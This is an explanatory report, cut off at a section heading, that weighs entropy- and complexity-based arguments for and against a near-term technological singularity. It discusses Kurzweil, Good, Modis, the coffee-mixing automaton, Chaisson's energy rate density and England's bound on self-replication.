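# Entropy, Complexity and the Case For and Against a Near-Term Technological Singularity

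## What do singularity, entropy and complexity mean here?

A technological singularity is a time when technological change becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. Stanislaw Ulam later reported a conversation in which his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, said that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected technological growth to look almost vertical before the middle of this century. In this report, "near-term" means by about 2050.

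Both sides of the debate use the ideas of entropy and complexity. Some writers hold that a civilisation's complexity must rise and then fall, as it does in many physical systems, and that ours is now near its peak. Others hold that complexity builds on itself, so it grows faster as it accumulates. Writers on both sides often use the same words for different things. In July 2026, for example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but he also described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which some definitions would not count as a singularity.

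### Three meanings of singularity

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term. The arguments from entropy and complexity depend mostly on three of them.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. A growth equation has a finite-time singularity if its solution becomes infinite at a definite date, but this does not mean that the real quantity will. The equation may describe real growth quite well as that date approaches, then fail because a factor it leaves out becomes important. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think that real progress could become infinite, and he regrets that the name has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

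Vinge and Kurzweil instead use "singularity" to mean a change too fast to foresee. Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded" and said the creation of superhuman intelligence would cause it. He listed computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain as possible routes to that intelligence. Kurzweil rejects the mathematical reading, and says in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* that no measurable quantity becomes infinite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that he took the metaphor from the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see.

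The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement, because the system also gets better at improving itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in that it explodes only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.8, a single improvement leads on average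 to only four more in total.

None of the three meanings implies another. Suppose that every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself and that each design takes two years. After a century there have been fifty generations, and capability has grown about 117-fold. Good's mechanism has operated throughout, yet nothing has become infinite, and a forecaster could have predicted all of it by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. To get an infinity, the design time must also shrink. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an example in which each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The steps then take two calendar years, one year, six months and so on, so an infinite number of generations fits into four years. Chalmers adds that known physics would stop the series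 somewhere.

An equation for population growth can contain a finite-time singularity without involving machines. If the equation stops holding before the singularity's date, the people alive then may notice nothing unusual. Change can become unforeseeable while every growth rate stays finite, as Kurzweil expects. Better human brains could also make change unforeseeable, as Vinge allowed.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the boldest versions of these ideas contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, denies both that the future beyond that point is unpredictable and that progress will stop following its old timescale. The criticism applies to Kurzweil, who in his epilogue compares the singularity to an event horizon and, in the same passage, puts civilisation's computing power in 2099 at 10^60 calculations per second.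 Kurzweil's defence is that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible, which is a much weaker claim than Vinge's.

### Three laws of growth

Write x for the size of whatever is growing, t for time, x₀ for the starting size and a for a positive constant.

Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = ax, with the solution x = x₀e^(at).

The percentage growth rate is always a, so every doubling takes the same time. The quantity grows without limit, but it is finite at every date.

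Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = ax², with the solution x = C/(T − t).

Here the percentage rate is ax, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls in a straight line, at a rate of a per year. It therefore reaches zero at T = 1/(ax₀), when x becomes infinite. (The constant C equals 1/a.) Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, as in Chalmers's shrinking design cycle.

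Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K), with the solution x = K/(1 + Be^(−at)), where B = K/x₀ − 1.

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if nature holds only a finite number of useful facts, because each discovery would leave fewer to find and make the next one harder. Some writers, including the forecaster Theodore Modis, use "singularity" for the point of fastest growth on such a curve. Yudkowsky objects that this only defines the word and makes no argument.

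All three curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
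| 200 | 54.60 | no value | 9.04 |

After ten years, the largest gap between any two curves is under 3%. The exponential and logistic curves stay within about 1% of each other for two decades, and a measurement error of that size would hide the difference. Yet the logistic curve will level off at 10, and another curve is only thirty years from the point where its equation breaks down.

The choice between exponential and hyperbolic growth matters more than the popular literature suggests, because an exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil writes of technology reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But the apparent bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. Predicting a particular year requires something more, such as a threshold (machines overtaking people at research, say) or a growth rate that itself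 rises. Kurzweil does claim that some growth rates are rising exponentially, which gives a steeper curve but one that is still finite at every date.

A more general equation, dx/dt = gx^φ, which Sandberg takes from the economics of growth, covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as x grows. If φ is even slightly above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date, and that date is very sensitive to φ. Starting from growth of 2% a year, x becomes infinite after 50 years if φ is 2 and after 500 years if φ is 1.1. Some economists exclude exponents above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, since nobody needs a model of something so complicated to hold for all time. That seems right, but it justifies using the equation only to describe the present,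 not to forecast the final years.

### Entropy and the second law

Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant of nature. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and we record only which half each one occupies, just one arrangement puts all of them on the left, while about 10^29 put fifty on each side. Molecules that wander at random will end up spread almost evenly because nearly all the arrangements are close to even. The second law of thermodynamics generalizes this observation. The entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not fall.

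Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average information, in bits, gained by learning the outcome of a random source. For outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads gives none. Shannon entropy is closely related to thermodynamic entropy, S. If all W arrangements of a gas are equally likely, it takes log₂ W bits to specify one of them, and S is that number times k ln 2. However, the second law concerns the thermodynamic entropy of isolated systems. The Shannon entropy of a text or a list of inventions can rise or fall without breaking any law of physics, so a writer who draws conclusions about one kind of entropy from the other needs an argument for doing so.

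An open system exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, and its entropy can fall as long as the surroundings gain at least as much. For example, a kilogram of water freezing at 0°C gives off about 334 kilojoules of heat, and its entropy falls by about 1,220 joules per kelvin as the molecules settle into an orderly lattice. If the surrounding air is at −10°C, the same heat raises the air's entropy by about 1,270 joules per kelvin, because a given amount of heat adds more entropy to a colder body. Total entropy therefore rises. The Earth's surface is also an open system. It receives energy from the hot Sun and sends the same amount back to space as heat at a much lower temperature, which carries away far more entropy than the sunlight brought in.

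Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), uses this point to defend his view that order grows as life and technology evolve. He correctly writes that evolution does not take place in a closed system (by "closed" he means isolated), so the second law does not forbid order from growing. But he also concludes that order increases exponentially, which does not follow from the system being open. Openness, which a pond has as much as a city, removes an objection to growing order but does not determine how fast it grows. Kurzweil's case for the rate rests on a different premise, that each stage of evolution supplies better tools for the next. He also defines "order" as how well information fits a purpose, which is not the same as low entropy. For a whole civilisation, it is hard to say what the purpose is, let alone measure the fit.

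### Complexity

In ordinary speech, complexity is how much structure a thing has. One well-defined measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) contrasts a long string of ones with a record of coin tosses. A program for a million ones needs little more than an instruction to print ones and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. A program for a million coin tosses must normally contain the tosses themselves. Almost all strings are similarly hard to shorten. At most about 2^(−r) of strings can be shortened by r bits, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits, according to a counting argument in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008).

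So pure noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity of all, which is hardly what anyone means by a complex society or a complex machine. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity as a remedy. Their idea was to describe only the regularities of an object and to leave its random details out. They treat the object x as a typical member of an ensemble E, a set of possible objects with a probability for each, and measure how long a program must be to describe the ensemble. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) writes the definition as

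effective complexity of x = min { K(E) : −log Pr_E(x) ≈ H(E) },

where K(E) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the ensemble and H(E) its Shannon entropy. The condition after the colon makes x typical of E.

This needs one more restriction. Every string of a million bits, even the string of ones, is formally typical of the set of all million-bit strings, and that set has a very short description. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes Gell-Mann and Lloyd as saying that without further conditions "every entity would come out simple!" They therefore also require the total information, K(E) + H(E), to be close to the Kolmogorov complexity of x itself. For the set of all million-bit strings, the total is about a million bits. This is close to the Kolmogorov complexity of a typical record of a million coin tosses, but far above that of a string that a 20-bit description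 can reproduce.

A crystal, a living cell and a gas can each be described by a file that lists the position of every atom. The file for a perfect crystal is easy to compress, because the pattern of one small block and the number of times it repeats are enough to reproduce it. Both the Kolmogorov complexity and the effective complexity of the crystal are therefore low. The file for the gas barely compresses, so its Kolmogorov complexity is enormous. But its effective complexity is tiny, because the gas is a typical member of an ensemble described by the kind and number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. The cell also contains plenty of randomness, such as the jostling of its water molecules, which goes into H(E). But a description of its ensemble must also cover the membranes, the thousands of kinds of protein and the genome whose sequences recur in those proteins, so its effective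 complexity is far greater than that of the crystal or the gas.

The measure has limitations. The observer partly decides what counts as a regularity, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves concede, according to *Measuring complexity* (2019). No general procedure can compute effective complexity. *A Unified Paradigm* points out that some highly organised objects score low, because a short program can generate them if it runs for long enough. Nobody can therefore measure the effective complexity of a civilisation directly, and writers who plot "complexity" against time are plotting a substitute they chose themselves.

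Using such substitutes, Modis and Kurzweil reach opposite conclusions. Modis defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows. He argues that entropy follows a logistic curve and is now near the midpoint, so complexity is near its peak and major changes will come further and further apart. Kurzweil, whose charts show the milestones of life and technology crowding together over billions of years, argues that complexity is about to grow explosively, because each gain speeds up the next and machines will soon take over producing the gains. Both cite past acceleration, which is consistent with either view because a logistic curve also accelerates before its midpoint.

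## Must complexity fall as entropy rises?

Modis argues from thermodynamics that complexity is near its peak. When someone pours cream into a cup of coffee, entropy rises until the two have mixed. The cup is easy to describe at the start, with cream on top and coffee below, and at the end, when it is a uniform brown. In between, tendrils of cream run through the coffee, and a full description would be long. If every system follows this path, a civilisation that has passed the middle should expect fewer major changes, and no singularity. This argument requires that the pattern holds in the cup, that it carries over to a civilisation, and that ours is near the middle.

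### The coffee automaton

The physicist Sean Carroll asked at a conference in 2011 why complexity seems to rise and then fall when entropy only rises, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched a possible answer soon afterwards. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, where "closed" means isolated, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) tried to measure the effect by simulating cream mixing into coffee. They represent the cup as an n by n grid, with ones for cream and zeros for coffee. The cream starts in the top half and the coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program picks a pair of neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them. They call this the interacting model, because cream can enter a cell only by displacing coffee. For comparison, they ran a non-interacting model, in which any number of cream particles can share a cell and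 each one moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. The team estimated entropy by compressing the full grid with gzip, a standard compression program. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of a small square around it and sorting the averages into three bins: mostly coffee, mostly cream, and mixed. They call the compressed size of the blurred grid its apparent complexity. Blurring discards the positions of single particles, much as Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity leaves out an object's random details. A fully mixed grid hardly compresses, so its entropy is high, but after blurring almost every cell falls in the "mixed" bin and the compressed file is tiny.

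In both models, entropy rose towards a maximum while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Doubling the side of the grid roughly doubled the maximum complexity and quadrupled both the maximum entropy and the time needed to reach the complexity peak.

Aaronson and colleagues realised that their method had produced part of the hump. If the blurred picture shades smoothly from cream to coffee, some row must lie on the border between "mostly cream" and "mixed", and tiny random differences determine which bin each of its cells falls into. The file then contains a random string of labels even though the picture is a smooth gradient. To remove this artefact, they used seven bins instead of three and reset any cell within one bin of its row's most common value to that value. The hump in the non-interacting model flattened out, but the one in the interacting model remained.

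They could also prove that the non-interacting model never becomes complex. Each particle wanders independently, so the average amount of cream at a given height depends only on the size of the grid and the time elapsed. If the squares used for blurring are large enough, the actual amounts almost always stay close to these averages. A short program can then reproduce the whole blurred picture from the grid width n and the number of steps t, which take about log₂ n + log₂ t bits to store. For a grid of 100 by 100 cells after 10,000 steps, this is about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead.

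A few days after the paper appeared online, Brent Werness, a probability theorist at the University of Washington, found a serious error in it. Aaronson explained in a blog post, also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that a 2009 theorem by the mathematician Thomas Liggett implies that apparent complexity stays low in the interacting model too. The remaining hump was probably the same border artefact, incompletely removed. Aaronson took responsibility for the mistake and maintained that the general idea and the way of measuring it were unaffected.

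In *Complexity and the Universe* (2025), an episode of his podcast, Carroll said that the team had still not revised the paper but had found a model in which apparent complexity does become large. In this "tectonic" model, blocks of the grid, with randomly chosen sizes and orientations, slide sideways. This movement resembles stirring, whereas swapping neighbours resembles cream diffusing through an undisturbed cup. Carroll suspects there is a theorem that complexity must be low when entropy is very low or very high, and can be high, but need not be, in between.

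That is weaker than the pattern Modis needs. Entropy rose from its minimum to its maximum in all of these models, but whether complexity appeared along the way depended on how the particles moved.

### Complexity as the rate of change of entropy

Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, turned the coffee cup into an equation. He defines entropy, S, as the information content of a system, and complexity, C, as its capacity to incorporate information at a given time. On these definitions entropy is the running total of complexity, so

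C = dS/dt.

He then argues that entropy traces an S-shaped curve, because it grew almost exponentially in the early universe and must eventually level off at a maximum. If the curve is logistic, with ceiling M and growth constant α, then

C = dS/dt = αS(1 − S/M).

Complexity then follows a bell-shaped curve, with a peak of αM/4 at the midpoint. Nobody disputes that step, but there are doubts about the definition of C and the assumption that S follows a logistic curve.

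*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) illustrates the equation with a fair six-sided die that people throw for centuries. Wear rounds its corners until it can also come to rest on one of them, and this seventh outcome makes the die harder to predict. Eventually the die becomes a perfect sphere, which lands the same way every time. Modis describes the sphere as a state of maximum entropy and minimal complexity.

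Shannon's formula gives the information in each throw as log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, for a fair die, 2.81 bits for seven equally likely outcomes, and zero for the sphere. The information per throw therefore starts high, rises by at most 9% and then drops to zero, which is not much like a bell curve. The total information from all the throws so far reaches its maximum at the end. If that total is the entropy and the information per throw is the complexity, then C = dS/dt is true of the die, but only because a total always grows by whatever is added to it. The equation would also be true of a die that never wore out, whose complexity would never fall, so the decline comes from the assumption that this die wears down.

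Modis also uses "complexity" to mean how difficult a system is to describe, and equates this with the system's capacity to incorporate information. But a description has a length in bits, while dS/dt is a rate, in bits per year. A frozen embryo needs a very long description, although almost nothing in it is changing. Exploding nitroglycerine produces entropy at an enormous rate but leaves little except hot gas.

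The two meanings also differ in the coffee automaton. Aaronson pointed out in a comment under his post that the non-interacting model should use up free energy, the energy available to do work, at a rate that rises, peaks and falls, at least on a suitable definition. At a fixed temperature and total energy, using up free energy amounts to producing entropy, so dS/dt follows the same curve. Yet no interesting structure ever forms, and apparent complexity stays low throughout.

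Ordinary diffusion also casts doubt on the S-shaped curve. When two liquids diffuse across a sharp boundary, the width of the mixed band and the standard entropy of mixing both grow as the square root of time. Entropy therefore rises fastest at the start and then keeps slowing, whereas an S-shaped curve starts slowly and rises fastest in the middle. If complexity were dS/dt, the cup would be most complex at the start, when the cream still lay in a layer on top.

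Modis cited the coffee paper as evidence that complexity follows a symmetric bell curve, but he relied on the curves from before the team corrected for the border artefact. In his 2026 article, he says more cautiously that Carroll and two collaborators "attempted" to explore the idea and that their study remains unpublished, but he does not mention the error.

A more general problem is that entropy does not determine complexity. In *On the Relationship between Complexity and Entropy for Markov Chains* (1991), Wentian Li measured a sequence's complexity by how much information its past carries about its future. He showed that sequences with the same entropy can have different complexities, and that sequences with the same complexity can have different entropies. The coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47 bits per toss, but past tosses carry no information about later ones, so its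 complexity on Li's measure is zero. A machine that prints heads or tails and repeats its previous symbol nine times in ten also gives 0.47 bits per symbol, but its past carries 0.53 bits of information about its future.

Modis accepts Li's result but argues that the equation may still hold widely, and is useful as intuition, because complexity is greatest when entropy grows fastest. That relationship holds for some systems and some measures, but under other measures complexity need not fall at all. For example, *Complexity, Entropy, and Markov Chains* (2019) conjectures that complexity in an isolated system, as defined there, always tends to grow until it reaches its maximum.

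### The Earth as an open system

Even a perfect coffee experiment would describe an isolated system, and a civilisation is an open one. The entropy of an open system obeys the balance

dS/dt = σ − J,

where σ is the entropy produced inside the system, which is never negative, and J is the entropy it exports minus the entropy it takes in. In an isolated system J is zero. In an open one, S falls whenever J is larger than σ and holds steady when the two are equal.

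The Earth sends out far more entropy than it receives. Sunlight comes from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvin, and the Earth radiates heat to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. The entropy of thermal radiation is 4/3 of its energy divided by its temperature, so each joule arrives with roughly 0.0002 joules per kelvin of entropy and leaves with roughly 0.005. Carroll describes the same result in photons. For each visible photon the Earth receives, it emits about twenty infrared ones, which together carry about twenty times the entropy. The planet absorbs around 1.2 × 10^17 watts, so it exports about 6 × 10^14 joules per kelvin every second. Living things and cities can maintain or increase their order within this flow without approaching equilibrium.

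The balance also implies that C = dS/dt is zero for any system in a steady state. If the Earth's surface exports entropy as fast as it produces it, the equation assigns zero complexity to a planet full of forests and cities. Replacing dS/dt with the production term, σ, doesn't solve the problem, because σ for the Earth as a whole depends mainly on how much sunlight the planet absorbs and turns into heat, and that has changed very little since people built the first cities. A bare rock in sunlight produces entropy in the same way. Carroll's example is the Moon, which has developed no life.

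Modis himself writes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the more humans decrease entropy locally, the more it increases elsewhere. But if society can export its entropy to its surroundings, the second law does not push society's own entropy towards a ceiling, and the logistic curve loses its physical basis. The supply of low-entropy sunlight will eventually end, but Modis puts the Sun's remaining life at about 5.5 billion years.

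Modis's answer to the open-system objection relies on the physicist W. T. Grandy, whose *Time Evolution In Macroscopic Systems. II* deals with entropy away from equilibrium. As Modis quotes him, Grandy holds that the rate at which entropy changes, not entropy itself, governs the processes we observe outside equilibrium. This is a good reason to pay attention to dS/dt, but a quantity that governs a process need not measure the structure the process creates. For example, when a copper rod carries heat steadily from a furnace to a bucket of ice, the total entropy of furnace, rod and ice keeps rising, but the only structure this creates in the rod is a smooth fall in temperature.

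In the 2026 article, Modis concedes that the equation stems from his particular definitions and that nobody can rigorously extend it to all cases. His example is thermodynamic equilibrium, where entropy no longer changes, so the equation makes complexity exactly zero. He adds that systems in equilibrium do have very low complexity, which is a reasonable defence for a cup of mixed coffee. The steady state is a more serious difficulty, because there the equation gives zero for plainly complex systems.

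### Carroll's timescale

In articles from 2022, 2025 and 2026, Modis quotes Carroll's 2016 book *The Big Picture* as saying that "complexity is about to begin declining". He takes this as support for a decline that begins in our time.

Carroll, however, is describing the whole universe. It began hot, dense and smooth, which takes few words to describe, and should end as almost empty space, which takes even fewer. Galaxies, stars and living things belong to the long period in between. In his podcast, Carroll puts maximum entropy about 10^100 years in the future, while the universe is now about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Ohio State University's announcement of a talk he gave there, *The 15th Annual Biard Lecture* (2025), says that complexity will fade "in the far future". On this scale, even "about to" could mean 140 million years, which is one per cent of the universe's present age.

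Carroll's view does not support a peak in complexity around the year 2000. He says he cannot tell how close we are to the peak. Nobody has a way to measure the complexity of the universe, and the answer would depend on how finely one describes the universe, how much life exists elsewhere and how far technology can go. He thinks our civilisation is only at the beginning of its technological development. He also says the biosphere's complexity is nowhere near levelling off, although a catastrophe could reduce it.

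Carroll dates the peak of star formation to about four billion years after the Big Bang, and the rate has declined since. The Earth formed more than five billion years after that peak, so life on Earth and all of human history arose during the decline. Even if the universe as a whole were past its peak complexity, technology on one planet could keep growing more complex for a very long time.

Carroll's estimates of entropy raise another difficulty for Modis. In units of Boltzmann's constant, the observable universe had an entropy of perhaps 10^10 at the beginning and about 10^88 once it had filled with hot particles. Black holes have since raised the figure to about 10^103, and it should end near 10^122. Today's value is therefore about one part in 10^19 of the final one. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, we would be near the start, where growth is still almost perfectly exponential.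 Modis's fit, which is based entirely on his list of historical milestones, instead puts us at 50.1% of the ceiling in 1990.

Modis could reply that the thermodynamic definitions of entropy are, as he says, not relevant to his paper. By "entropy" he means information content from a human point of view. But the second law doesn't guarantee that this quantity keeps rising or that it has a ceiling. He needs physical entropy to explain why there should be an S-shaped curve, and a different entropy to place us at its midpoint.

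A sounder version of the thermodynamic argument sets a limit on complexity. In *A simple treatment of complexity*, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2013) considers the gap between the maximum entropy the universe can reach and its entropy now, ΔS = S_max − S. At constant temperature and energy, the remaining free energy is T·ΔS. Building or maintaining complexity uses free energy, so nothing complex can survive once the gap closes. But a large gap does not guarantee complexity. On Lineweaver's account, the gap was widest soon after the Big Bang, when the universe had no stars or planets. The limit takes effect only at the heat death of the universe, and cosmologists dispute whether the gap will ever close. Several have drawn curves on which it keeps widening, though Lineweaver argues that they are mistaken.

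### The edge of chaos

Modis also draws on research on networks and adaptive systems. According to Modis, the biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "complexity catastrophe" to explain why a network with too many connections has as little complexity as one with too few. Kauffman, the computer scientist Christopher Langton and others explored the related idea that many systems behave most richly at the "edge of chaos", near the boundary between rigid order and randomness. Modis asks whether the acceleration of the past few centuries might show a civilisation approaching that boundary.

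A global economy has far more connections than a set of isolated villages, and a failure in one place can spread to others, so the comparison has some appeal. But these results relate complexity to the amount of order or the number of connections in a system. They produce a bell-shaped curve over time only if society keeps moving in one direction, through the complex region and beyond it. Kauffman and Langton also consider whether adaptive systems evolve towards the boundary. If they do and tend to stay there, complexity would rise and remain high. To apply the idea to society, one would need to measure its connections, find the density at which complexity starts to fall, and show that we are close to it, but Modis offers no such measurement.

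He now makes more modest claims for the whole argument than he did earlier. The 2022 paper says that complexity has peaked and begun to decline. The 2026 article describes its use of thermodynamics as an analogy, calls the milestones an approximate indicator, and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. An analogy can suggest that a logistic curve is worth trying, but it cannot show that society follows one or that the midpoint has arrived. The case for a peak in our time therefore depends on the dates of the milestones.

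## Does thermodynamics favour ever more complex systems?

Some writers conclude, contrary to Modis, that thermodynamics makes complexity rise, perhaps towards a singularity. They start from the fact that the Earth is an open system, which undermines his case. But openness only permits complexity to grow. Forecasting that growth also requires evidence that matter in a flow of energy tends to become more complex, and some idea of how fast.

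### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson believes the tendency shows up in measurements. He finds information and entropy production hard to define and harder to measure, so in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* he proposed a simpler yardstick:

energy rate density = energy flowing through a system per second ÷ the system's mass.

He divides by mass because far more energy flows through a star than through an amoeba, yet the star is surely less complicated. The values below, in watts per kilogram, come from *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012).

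| System | Energy rate density (W/kg) |
|---|---:|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Humanity as a whole | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8,200 |

The later a system appeared in the history of the universe, the higher its power per kilogram tends to be, and the rise has accelerated. Chaisson puts hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago at 3 W/kg, farmers 10,000 years ago at 10, industrial societies two centuries ago at 50 and today's richest countries at 200. On those figures, the doubling time fell from about 170,000 years to 4,200 and then to 100, so growth was faster than exponential.

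Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity is near, but he uses "singularity" to mean any major evolutionary milestone, such as the first stars, the origin of life or the birth of language. He doubts that the next one will matter more than these did. He says his data cannot show whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them, because "evolution is not a predictive science". He also finds that energy rate density within a single type of system often follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Unlike Modis, he sees no decline afterwards in systems that survive.

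Chaisson's chart of societies and machines cannot give a date for a singularity either. Both axes are logarithmic, so its straight lines show power laws, not exponential growth as Chaisson claims. If the time axis counts years before the present, a power law that rises toward the present reaches infinity at the present, whatever year Chaisson draws the chart.

The measure is easy to calculate, applies to galaxies as well as cars, and puts stars, plants and brains in a plausible order. But the result depends on what you choose to weigh. For humanity, Chaisson divides the world's energy use, about 18 trillion watts, by the body weight of seven billion people. He leaves out the weight of buildings and roads, though much of the energy goes into heating those buildings and moving vehicles along those roads. If each person's share of them weighed ten tonnes, including it would lower humanity's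 figure from 50 to about 0.26 W/kg, less than that of a single human body.

The ranking also fails for familiar activities and objects. By Chaisson's figures, a person uses about 5 W/kg playing the violin, 8 cutting down trees and 20 cycling. He takes this as evidence that more complex tasks need more energy, but few people would call felling a tree more complex than playing a violin. A one-kilogram kettle with a two-kilowatt element scores 2,000 W/kg, over a hundred times the figure for a brain. Chaisson accepts that fighter jets rank far above computers, and suggests that flying is extraordinarily complex.

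### A chip against a brain

An AI chip shows both problems. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. Its main piece of silicon covers about 814 square millimetres and weighs roughly 1.5 grams, so its energy rate density is about 470,000 W/kg, some 30,000 times the brain's. But the chip cannot run without memory, cooling and a power supply. Nvidia's server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which comes to 78 W/kg, or five times the brain's. Neither ratio measures how well the hardware performs any task compared with the brain.

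Energy rate density can also fall when a machine improves. If engineers find a way to do the same calculations on the same chip with half the power, its energy rate density halves. Chaisson's figures for computers show this effect. A cabinet of the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s drew about 22 kilowatts, and he says that a 60-watt laptop later nearly matched the early supercomputers. Despite decades of progress in computing, their energy rate densities are almost the same, at 32 and 28 W/kg, because the laptop was also much lighter.

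Something similar may happen in chemistry. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* suggests that reaction networks sustained by a flow of energy can come under pressure to use it more efficiently, and that early life may have too. A rise in energy per kilogram is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in capability.

### What England's inequality bounds

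Chaisson's trend would be more convincing if a known mechanism produced it. The physicist Jeremy England looked for one in the thermodynamics of things that copy themselves. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) starts from the fact that the laws governing colliding particles work equally well in reverse. If a microscopic change releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, the reverse change is less likely by a factor of e^(−Q/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant.

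England then grouped the microscopic arrangements into two classes, one bacterium with its food and two bacteria with less food, and averaged over every path from the first to the second. The result is

Q/kT + ΔS + ln P ≥ 0.

Here Q is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy in units of k, and P is the probability that two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and its food within one division time. That probability is tiny, so its logarithm is a large negative number, and the heat must be large enough to offset it.

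To estimate P for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, England considered the chance that all 1.6 billion peptide bonds holding the cell's proteins together would break within twenty minutes. A single bond normally lasts about 600 years. He estimated a minimum heat release of roughly 85 kT per bond. A real bacterium releases 220 kT per bond, less than three times that minimum.

For replicators that copy themselves at rate g and decay at rate δ, England wrote the limit as

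entropy produced per copy ≥ k ln(g/δ).

Jeremy England applied his lower bound on the heat released by self-replication to a short RNA molecule that copies itself in a test tube, in a reaction that releases about 10 kilocalories per mole. RNA lasts around four years before it breaks, so doubling every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, which this reaction does. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA at that speed.

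So the inequality gives the minimum heat that copying must release. It doesn't imply that matter releasing heat will copy itself, and a bonfire gives off plenty of heat without copying anything. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation without random dynamics and found it based on serious physical ideas. But he concludes only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster, not that it will.

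Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that even the limit on growth fails. England's δ refers to an exact reversal, in which a bacterium turns back into the food and oxygen that made it. Kolchinsky extended the inequality from one replicator to a population of n:

entropy produced per copy ≥ k[ln(g/δ) + ln n].

For a million replicators, the last term adds about 14k. It grows without limit as n increases, so no finite amount of entropy production can satisfy the inequality for every population size. Kolchinsky concludes that a replicator cannot have both a constant copying rate per head and a constant rate of exact reversal. Dead bacteria break down into other substances, so their decay is a separate process from copying, and no universal law ties the two rates to the heat released. The general relation between heat and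 irreversibility still holds, but it applies to any process, living or not.

### Driven matter

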